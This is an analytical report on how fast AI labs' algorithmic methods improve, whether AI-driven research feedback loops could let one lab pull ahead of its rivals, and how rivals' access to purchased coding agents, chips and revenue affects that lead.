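Earlier researchers assumed there were no differences between companies. In 2024, Ho and others studied 231 language models and found that the training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8-fold gain in compute efficiency per year (1.8 to 5.3). The estimate covers only pretraining, the initial stage of training. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises the study.

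Ho now thinks the paper was wrong to assume that all labs had equally good methods and data at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate might be as much as 9 times slower than the paper's estimate. The assumption could also make the estimate too low. For instance, if the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the gains from their methods will be attributed to compute.

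Later estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running open models, adjusts for cheaper hardware, and finds a gain of about 3-fold per year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell, and its highest estimate is 60-fold per year. Epoch AI's collection of published estimates runs from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

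Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things. Reaching an old level of capability with less compute is easier than reaching a new one, because a lab can learn from models that already exist. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the same period, the best scores rose mainly because labs used more compute. A frontier lab's research speed depends on progress at the highest capability levels, so a rate measured at low levels could greatly overstate it.

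*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both approaches. Its direct check identifies models that matched earlier ones with less compute, but there were too few of them to test whether the efficiency gain depended on how much compute a model used.

Ho does give one estimate from within a single lab. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. From the relationship between compute and scores among OpenAI's other models, Ho infers that OpenAI's methods improved 2- to 5-fold per year. This estimate avoids differences between labs, but it relies on one pair of models, averages over about five years, and would not show a change of pace in 2026.

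### Gains that grow with compute

All these estimates treat a better method as a fixed multiplier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models, swapping modern components for older ones, and measuring how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted improvement of 21.7-fold, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. A lab that multiplies the gains from its separate experiments may therefore overestimate its effective compute.

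The biggest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM for an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient for a harder one that took more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the amounts of compute that notable models used in 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 work by Ho and others. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain comes from the transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, the total gain might be 20-fold.

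A gain of this kind is roughly

multiplier = k × (training compute)^γ

with γ above 0, so the multiplier rises whenever compute does, even if nobody has a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues show how badly this can mislead. They take a series of modern transformers whose compute grows about fourfold per year. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency appears to improve by 63% per year, which implies a γ of about 0.35. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, and the rate of progress is zero.

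Two labs could therefore appear to differ in research speed even if neither is inventing anything. Suppose both use the same transformer recipe, but one increases its training compute fourfold per year and the other threefold. Measured against LSTMs, the first lab's methods would improve by 62% per year (4^0.35 ≈ 1.62) and the second's by 47% (3^0.35 ≈ 1.47), entirely because the first lab is buying chips faster.

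Measured gains can also appear well after the research that produced them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. A research breakthrough that raises A to 30 changes nothing at first, because T is still 10. When the lab later raises T to 30, capability rises to 900, compared with 300 if the breakthrough had never happened. An outsider would see no progress in the year of the breakthrough and a burst of it in the year of the larger training run. If agents find methods that only help at a larger scale, a lab could do research much faster for some time before its scores improve.

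Gains from today's research may not depend this much on scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs they drew conclusions about, and they ran none on data or post-training. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. Mertens and colleagues checked whether β had risen over time, as it should if newer methods do better at large scale. It rose from 0.64 to 0.77 to 0.80, but the changes were small enough to be chance.

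If gains depend on scale, the same discovery is worth more to a lab with more compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that some innovations may suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and agent software. A multiplier measured at one lab might be much smaller at another, even if the second lab copied the method exactly.

### What a per-lab rate would require

To measure how fast one lab's methods are improving, someone would have to train models with the lab's old and new recipes, using the same amounts of compute. A complete recipe includes the data, the model design and the training method. The table shows an invented result.

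| Target score | Compute with the January 2025 recipe | Compute with the January 2026 recipe | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10^22 | 5 × 10^21 | 2 |
| 120 | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3 |
| 130 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 | 5 |

The lab's methods improved by a factor of 2 to 5 over the year, depending on scale. If that factor kept growing about 1.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be between 12 and 13 for targets that the old recipe needs 10^26 operations to reach. The lab could only confirm this by running the old recipe at that scale, which would be expensive. Smaller tests are affordable, since a test with 10^24 operations takes a thousandth of the compute of a 10^27 run.

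A fair comparison requires tuning the old recipe as carefully as the new one. Otherwise, the old recipe can look worse simply because nobody has adjusted its settings for the larger test. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gaps they found. The performance tests should also be private and new to both recipes, so that the new one doesn't score higher because it was tuned to them.

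One comparison gives a rate of progress, so detecting a change in that rate takes at least two. Suppose the lab's methods improve 4-fold in one year and 8-fold in the next, measured at the same scale. In logarithmic terms, progress was 1.5 times as fast in the second year. If each multiplier could be off by a factor of 1.25 in either direction, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.98. Repeating the measurements with several random starting points and several targets would narrow the range.

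Measuring a single lab's progress also requires compute logs. These would have to cover post-training, teacher models and synthetic data production, or distilled models would look too efficient. They should also record experiment compute, because faster algorithmic progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting the growth in experiment compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, compared with METR's guess of 80%.

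Greenblatt's formula shows why the difference is so large. If AI multiplies researchers' work by 2.5 and the lab raises experiment compute to 2.5 times its earlier trend, algorithmic progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. The extra work alone would make it 1.66 times as fast (2.5^0.55), accounting for 44% of the increase. Without a record of experiment compute, an outsider could attribute the whole increase to AI.

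An inspector with inside access could get the logs. METR saw data on training compute at Anthropic, though Lorica notes that it didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems. Records of past experiments should also be available, since a lab has to compare a new method with its current one before adopting it. An inspector could use these records to build a rough history of multipliers without any new training, but they would over-represent ideas that worked, and combining the multipliers could count overlapping gains more than once.

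Reruns are harder to get because they require the lab's chips, its old code and data, and some of its engineers' time. An inspector can design the tests and watch them run, but can't carry them out without the lab's cooperation. Repeated measurements require either continuing access or old recipes that the lab has kept in working order. With those recipes, an inspector could measure progress over several past years in one visit.

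Comparing two labs would require the same tests, the same amounts of compute and a common reference. An open model's recipe could serve as the reference, since both labs could run it without revealing their own methods. Each lab would then need to disclose only its multipliers over that recipe at a few fixed scales, once or twice a year. Labs may not accept even that. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published assessment to avoid helping its rivals.

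## Would a faster lab keep pulling further ahead?

A faster lab keeps pulling further ahead only if its lead speeds it up by more than its rivals gain from copying it. Published estimates don't rule this out once AI does nearly all of the research. If rivals close half of any gap every six months, though, the lead probably levels off at several months. That lead could still matter a great deal, because if every lab's progress speeds up, each month behind means a bigger difference in what the labs' models can do.

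### Two feedback loops

Two feedback loops could help a faster lab pull further ahead. Each model helps build the next one. A better model also wins customers, and the lab spends the revenue on chips, which allow more experiments and larger training runs.

The research loop could add far more labour than hiring. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens each on average. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. But even 2 million would be far more than the few thousand researchers a lab employs, and a rival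 without such a model would have nothing comparable.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a strong form of the argument, common among people who expect superintelligence soon. They believe that once AI does most or all AI research, a lab's pace depends only on how good its best AI is at research, so the first lab to reach that point can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the weaker claim that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

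### From Good to AI 2027

The mathematician I. J. Good described the research loop in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, gave a numerical version in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord points out that nobody expects this to happen, because physical limits would stop the process first.

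Those early arguments did not consider rival projects. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one project could outpace its rivals. Yudkowsky thought one project might improve its AI so quickly that it outgrew everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, which projects would copy from each other or trade, so no single project would get far ahead.

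The disagreement is still largely about how much leaks out of a project. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) represents both views in one mathematical model. In the model, closed labs keep the feedback inside one organisation, while exchange between labs spreads it across the whole network. The parameters are illustrative, so the model can't show which view is closer to the truth.

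The best-known recent version is the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group behind it, now the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that real progress was slower than in the scenario, but the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecast dates earlier.

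| Date | Forecast or finding |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely single year for human-level AI, though the authors' median dates are somewhat later |
| February 2026 | Measured progress runs at about 65% of the scenario's pace (about 75% after a July revision) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
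| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

In November, Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change in their forecast. They infer a 1.7-fold speed-up from that assessment, but the chance of this was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their own model. Greenblatt had also predicted a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

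Lifland and colleagues projected in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the growth in researcher uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, while extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work done by AI gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. Most of these projections rely on data from one lab, and none estimates how far the second lab would be behind the first. They support the idea that the research loop is strong, but if it were strong at every lab, the order of the labs would not change.

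### When progress feeds itself

Most forecasts of this kind use a growth model that economists developed for the whole economy. In its simplest form,

rate of improvement = c × (research effort)^λ × (software quality)^(1 − β)

Software quality usually means how efficiently a lab's methods use compute. c is a constant. λ measures how much progress increases with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. λ is lower if people duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the percentage rate of improvement halves each time software quality doubles.

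Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because of the extra effort, and divides it by 2^β because new ideas are harder to find. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

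Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which makes r about 1.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. A lab would then make a year's worth of today's progress in five weeks.

This example uses a λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the same calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17.

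The equation also gives a condition for one lab to pull away from another. Suppose lab A's software is twice as good as lab B's, and neither learns from the other. Because A's next ideas are harder to find, it needs 1.65 times B's research effort (2^(1/r), with these values) to improve at the same percentage rate. If AI does all the research and the labs have equally many chips, A has twice B's effort and pulls away. If people still do much of the work, and better software gives A only 1.5 times B's effort, B gradually catches up. So a lead could shrink while human researchers are still essential and start to grow when they no longer are.

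### Estimates of the returns

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI by comparing growth in the number of published papers with growth in efficiency. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) made a newer estimate and compared it with earlier ones. These include work by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden at Forethought, a research group that studies software feedback, and an estimate that Ege Erdil and others made from computer chess.

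| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Efficiency of running and training language models |
| Erdil and others | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |

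Most central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values above and below 1. The measurements behind them are also crude. Ho and Whitfill note that counting papers on language processing misses ideas that language models use from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. It also misses most of the work inside AI labs, which goes into training models rather than writing papers.

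They therefore tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about 3 times as efficient each year. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on staff, those figures imply an r of about 0.96.

Accounting for compute makes the case for acceleration much weaker. The historical estimates come from years in which researchers and chips both increased, but the software loop adds only AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour has a weight of one-third, the returns to adding labour alone are a third as large, and all their estimates fall below 1. The language-model estimate, the most favourable in the table, drops from 1.89 to 0.63, though it would be 1.04 with Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55. Whether it exceeds the threshold of 1 therefore depends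 on how much labour matters relative to experiment compute.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that most models combine. AI can do the same research tasks with less compute, or it can learn to do more of the tasks. A lasting acceleration needs both, because without new abilities the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and without better efficiency the lab has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. The returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new abilities, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

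Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and progress accelerated by itself in 49% of runs. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% probability, because the input ranges are rough and the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. Progress accelerated by itself in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency growth, but in none of the fifth with the slowest.

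These estimates are also hard to apply to one lab, because most of them describe a whole field whose members learn from each other. A lab that accelerated alone would probably get lower returns than the field did. For example, if a lab's own staff supply half of the ideas it uses, doubling its research effort increases its supply of ideas by only 50%.

A July note on recursive self-improvement from METR (2026) concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It lists shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as reasons an acceleration might fade, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The threshold of 1 determines whether acceleration sustains itself in the long run, but a lab could gain several months on its rivals even from a speed-up that fades after a year.

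### Why a constant delay can become a bigger gap

A lab can stay three months behind the leader and still fall further behind in capability if both labs speed up. Suppose both gain 14 points a year on a capability index. A three-month delay is then a gap of 3.5 points. If both later gain 28 points a year, the same delay is a gap of 7 points.

The effect is larger when progress keeps accelerating. If lab B follows the path in Chan and colleagues' example three months behind lab A, A's software is 1.6 times as good as B's while software quality doubles every 4.5 months. A's software is 5.2 times as good as B's when A's progress is five times as fast as at the start, and 14 times as good when it is ten times as fast. By then, A's lead equals 17 months of progress at the original rate.

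Neither lab in this example is better at research, and with equally good models they would progress at the same speed. But on the day A reaches ten times its original pace, B has reached only 3.6 times, so A is moving 2.8 times as fast. Someone who compared them that day could easily take this as proof that A had found a better way of working.

The delay also matters more if each round of improvement gets shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Training runs can take three months or more, so a lab three months behind today may be about one generation behind. If a generation took two weeks, the same delay would cover about six generations. Ord thinks the generation time will eventually reach a minimum. That would rule out infinite growth in a finite time, but growth could still be faster than exponential, and the gap could still widen.

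### A leader and a follower

So far the follower has either learned nothing from the leader or kept to a fixed delay. In practice, how far behind it falls depends on how fast it copies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a simple equation for this. Gan's subject is rivalry between countries, but the equation works for labs too. The follower makes progress through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader:

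monthly change in lead = leader's speed − follower's own speed − (share closed × lead)

The lead stops growing when the follower catches up as much each month by copying as the leader pulls ahead through faster research. At that point, the lead equals the difference in their monthly research speeds divided by the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for real labs. The lead is in months of progress at the follower's own pace, the pace it would manage without copying. Suppose half of any gap closes in six months, which is 11.55% a month (ln 2 / 6). If the leader runs at 1.5 times the follower's own pace, its lead settles at 0.5 / 0.1155, or about 4.3 months. At 2 times, it settles at about 8.7 months.

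If the two labs start level, the faster one gains half of its eventual lead in the first six months and three-quarters in the first year. After that, the leader still does more research, but the follower gets a growing share of its progress from copying. Once a lead has settled at 4.3 months, both labs make 1.5 months' worth of progress each month. The follower gets 1 month's worth from its own research and 0.5 from copying.

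At 1.5 times the follower's own pace, the leader covers its lead of 4.3 months of progress in 2.9 months, so the follower reaches each level 2.9 months later than the leader. At twice the follower's pace, the delay is 4.3 months. As long as the follower can keep closing half of any gap in six months, the delay stays below 8.7 months, however fast the leader becomes.

This version has no feedback loop. To add one, suppose each month of lead raises the leader's speed by 5% of the follower's pace. A leader that starts at 1.5 times the follower's pace then runs at 1.6 times once it is two months ahead. The lead grows without limit if feedback adds more to it than copying removes, which happens when copying takes longer than about 14 months (ln 2 / 0.05) to close half of a gap.

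| Time for half of a gap to close | Lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 6.0 months | 7.5 months | 7.6 months |
| 12 months | 5.7 months | 10.9 months | 24 months | 64 months |
| 24 months | 6.8 months | 15.6 months | 60 months | No limit |

The 14-month threshold matters less than it first seems, because in the middle row the lead would take decades to get close to its limit. After two years, the lead is 10.9 months in a case that levels off and 15.6 months in one that never does. If the labs are racing towards a goal two years away, how fast rivals copy matters more than whether the lead would eventually stop growing.

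If AI does all the research, it is plausible that a month of progress makes a lab 5% faster. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, a month of progress at the starting pace makes a lab about 6% faster, or about 4% if λ is 1 and r is unchanged. Today's labs still rely on people for planning and judgement, so a month of progress probably speeds them up by less.

Gan uses a copying rate of 10.6% a month, which closes half of a gap in about six and a half months. The figure comes from forecasters' judgements about a country six months behind, not from data on labs. If it were right for labs, even 6% feedback would not make the lead grow without limit, because copying would remove more of the lead than feedback added. Observed catch-up times are therefore more informative about compounding than another estimate of r would be.

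However, copying may not keep up when research accelerates. Suppose AI makes both labs' own research three times as fast, but the follower still needs six months to close half of a gap. Without feedback, a lead worth 4.3 months of progress at the old rate grows to 13 months, though the follower is still 2.9 months behind in calendar time. The leader also makes more progress each month, so the feedback strengthens. If agents speed up copying as much as research, the lead stays at 4.3 months. That might happen because reproducing a known result is a clearer task than finding a new one, but the follower would still have to wait for something to copy and then train its own model.

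### What slows the leader and helps the follower

A lead can also slow the leader relative to the follower, because the leader has already used the easiest ideas while the follower still has them available. Cotra raises this problem for Anthropic. With Ho and Whitfill's weight on compute and the λ and β from Chan and colleagues' example, each month of lead would make the leader about 8% slower relative to the follower, even if AI did all the research. In the leader-and-follower example, a lab that began at 1.5 times its rival's pace would then end up only 2.6 months ahead, instead of 4.3.

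The follower saves effort because it can skip the leader's failed experiments and aim at a level already known to be possible. But copying helps it approach the leader more than it helps it overtake. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, and the follower depends on its own slower research.

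This helps a leader that has to pause, as OpenAI did when it stopped some of its training after a security failure. In the example with a 4.3-month lead, a leader that stopped all research would stay ahead for about three and a half months. A two-week stop would shorten its lead by about 0.7 months.

Limits on compute also reduce the benefit of a better agent, especially if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments must grow this way, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. If further research improved these predictions, a lab with good agents could work around part of the compute shortage.

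### Revenue and chips

The second loop is harder for rivals to copy. A rival can learn a training method from a paper or a former employee, but it has to buy its own chips. If money from a better model pays for more compute than rivals can afford, a brief software lead could become a longer-lasting hardware lead.

The loop may not compound, however. Suppose a better model gives lab A 20% more revenue than lab B, so A buys 20% more chips for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, A's algorithmic progress becomes about 8.5% faster than B's. For the lead to compound through this route alone, the faster progress would have to bring A more than another 20% in revenue. That might happen if all customers wanted the best model, but probably not if most were content with one a few months behind. The extra chips would also allow larger training runs, which would strengthen the loop.

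Evidence up to spring 2026 suggests that an early lead in revenue doesn't stop rivals from catching up. Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, and that Anthropic had caught up. OpenAI had started with far more customers and money, so if revenue alone were enough to make a lead grow, OpenAI should have moved further ahead.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
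|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth up to spring 2026 | About 10-fold a year | 3- to 4-fold a year |
| Growth in compute spending, 2026 estimates | 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year |

The growth rates for compute are Epoch AI's estimates, and they don't show which lab has more compute. If the two labs started with equal compute and gave the same share of it to experiments, Anthropic would have a third more experiment compute after a year. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make its algorithmic progress about 14% faster than OpenAI's, even with the same coding agents. If OpenAI started with a third more compute, Anthropic would only have caught up after a year.

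Revenue also buys less compute when chips are scarce. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would have multiplied it 81-fold in a year. Todd thought this couldn't continue, partly because there wasn't enough compute. The price of renting a leading AI chip had risen by 30% in four months, after years in which compute became about 30% cheaper annually. When labs bid against each other for chips, some of their extra revenue goes to higher prices, and rivals can't quickly catch up with a lab that secured its chips earlier just by spending more.

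Serving customers also uses chips. A lab that sells more access to its model has more money for next year's data centres but less computing power for this year's research. It could keep its best model private to protect its head start, but then it would earn nothing from that model. Investors ease this trade-off by letting a lab buy chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, though they can do the same for a lab that is behind.

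Google is the clearest case of a rival that doesn't need the loop, because it can pay for data centres out of its search and advertising business and designs its own AI chips. Todd couldn't separate Gemini's revenue from the rest of Google's, but thought Gemini's usage had probably grown faster than OpenAI's and more slowly than Anthropic's. If another lab's agents gave its researchers 1.5 times the uplift that Google DeepMind's gave, Greenblatt's formula implies that Google DeepMind could match that lab's algorithmic progress with about 1.64 times as much experiment compute. Google DeepMind could also train larger models, and training compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models.

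## Can rivals use the same AI tools?

Rivals can buy much the same tools, but usually a month or more after the leading lab's own staff get them, and sometimes in a more restricted form. This access is the main argument against a lead based on tools. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their coding agents, so if a new agent makes OpenAI's researchers faster, a rival can subscribe on release day and get nearly the same help. Liberty cites a report that Meta, which trains its own models, spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Buyers can also switch whenever another lab's agent becomes the best.

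If this argument is right, a lab keeps only a head start on each model and whatever it saves by running the model itself. Both could still matter, particularly if the lab refuses to sell access to its rivals or waits a long time before selling it to anyone.

### How long labs keep a model to themselves

Labs rarely publish when their staff first got access to a model, but Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal use to 24 February, after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

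Private use of GPT-6 Astra began by 7 August 2026 at the latest, but we don't know exactly when. On that date, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described internal tests of the model from the previous few days.

| Model | Staff had it by | Outsiders got it | Private-use period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, selected partners only | 24 February | 7 April | 6 weeks |
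| Mythos, safer version | 24 February (original version) | June | 14 to 18 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August at the latest, perhaps late July | 3 September | At least 4 weeks, perhaps 6 |

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during those weeks, often with more freedom and less supervision than they had given earlier models. How much time the model saved depends on whose estimate of researcher uplift we use. Greenblatt's low guess implies progress 1.18 times as fast as without AI, which would gain Anthropic about a week by 7 April and 17 to 23 days by its June release. The staff's estimate implies progress 1.75 times as fast, which would gain about a month by April and two to three months by June.

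These figures are upper limits on what Anthropic gained over its rivals, because they compare using Mythos Preview with using no AI. Rivals had their own models and could pay to use Anthropic's earlier ones.

The only account of what OpenAI staff gained from Astra is the Codex lead's remark that some plans moved forward by six months. OpenAI also restricted the model for much of the time it was in private use.

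How much a private-use period helps a lab depends on how often its staff get a new model. If they get one every three months and outsiders get it six weeks later, the staff have a better tool about half the time. If outsiders wait three months or more, the staff are always at least one model ahead. Anthropic waited long enough before the June release to give its staff that constant lead, if they were getting new models every three months.

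### Terms against competitors

OpenAI's terms have long barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A lab that trains a model on Astra's answers clearly breaks that rule. The rule is less clear for a lab whose engineers ask Codex to fix a data pipeline, even if the data will later train a competing model. OpenAI would also find this use hard to detect, since an AI lab's request to fix a pipeline looks much like a bank's.

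Sellers can refuse to deal with a competitor altogether. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that "we cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms". It added that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI broke those terms.

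OpenAI proposed to keep its existing models in Cursor until 12 November, eleven weeks after the notice, but to supply no new ones. Astra came out six days after the notice, so Cursor never got it. The decision concerned Cursor, and OpenAI didn't announce whether SpaceX's AI researchers could still subscribe to Codex themselves. They could also try another lab's agent. If Anthropic sold them an equally good one, a refusal by OpenAI alone would hardly slow them down, but a refusal by both companies could leave them well behind.

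ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies, but Microsoft has the right to resell its models through the cloud service Azure and doesn't apply the same restrictions. In June, Constantin reported in *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (2026) that ByteDance was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models. By November, ByteDance was in advanced talks to add about $500 million, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026).

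*字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* (吕, 2026) reports that Microsoft believes ByteDance uses the models mainly for tasks such as software development. If so, ByteDance is buying the kind of help that a lab's own coding agents give its researchers. The talks angered OpenAI, which has complained to Microsoft that Chinese firms distil its models, but the reports on the deal don't accuse ByteDance of distillation.

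ByteDance's case suggests that a lab can't fully control who uses its models once a partner with its own commercial interests can sell them. But Microsoft can resell only what OpenAI has released to it, so a reseller can help a rival get around a ban but doesn't shorten the time a lab has a new model to itself.

### What agents cost

A rival that buys agents pays the seller's prices, while the lab that built them pays only to run them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far its prices exceed its costs. If its costs are half its list prices, a rival with the same budget for agents can run only half as many as OpenAI can.

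Large companies can probably afford to buy agents on a similar scale to OpenAI's. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher was using AI at a rate of about $600,000 a year in October. The $1 billion a year that ByteDance spends with Microsoft would pay for about 1,700 people at that rate. The true number would be lower, because heavy users pull OpenAI's average above its median and ByteDance doesn't spend all of that money on AI research. The same rate would cost a start-up with 50 researchers $30 million a year, which would be a much bigger burden.

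In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half every 3.2 months. At that rate, a rival that pays twice what OpenAI pays could match the number and quality of agents OpenAI can run today, for the same money, about three months later. After a year, AI help that now costs $600,000 per researcher would cost about $46,000.

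Some prices have fallen much faster. In less than eighteen months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. But the cost of finishing a two-day research task might fall more slowly than the cost of answering benchmark questions, because a weaker agent can get stuck however cheap it is.

The lower prices are also for a fixed level of capability, while researchers at the leading labs keep moving to better models. A rival that waits for Astra's level of performance to become cheap will save a lot of money but end up with an outdated tool.

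A lab may also be able to run more agents in-house than its customers can. In one experiment, Anthropic's agents worked for more than two weeks on rewriting the company's desktop app. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, estimates that the experiment started thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of agents. A customer might hit usage limits long before reaching that number.

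Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. Large corporate customers have separate contracts, but the freeze shows that a lab short of chips may turn buyers away.

A lab can also use its agents to make its own hardware cheaper to run. Liberty describes how OpenAI used its models to help design a chip called Jalapeño, and then used Codex with Astra to help program it. On selected parts of OpenAI's open models, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If OpenAI got the same gain across all its agents, the cost of running them would fall by a third or more. At Epoch AI's rate, prices fall by that much in two to three months.

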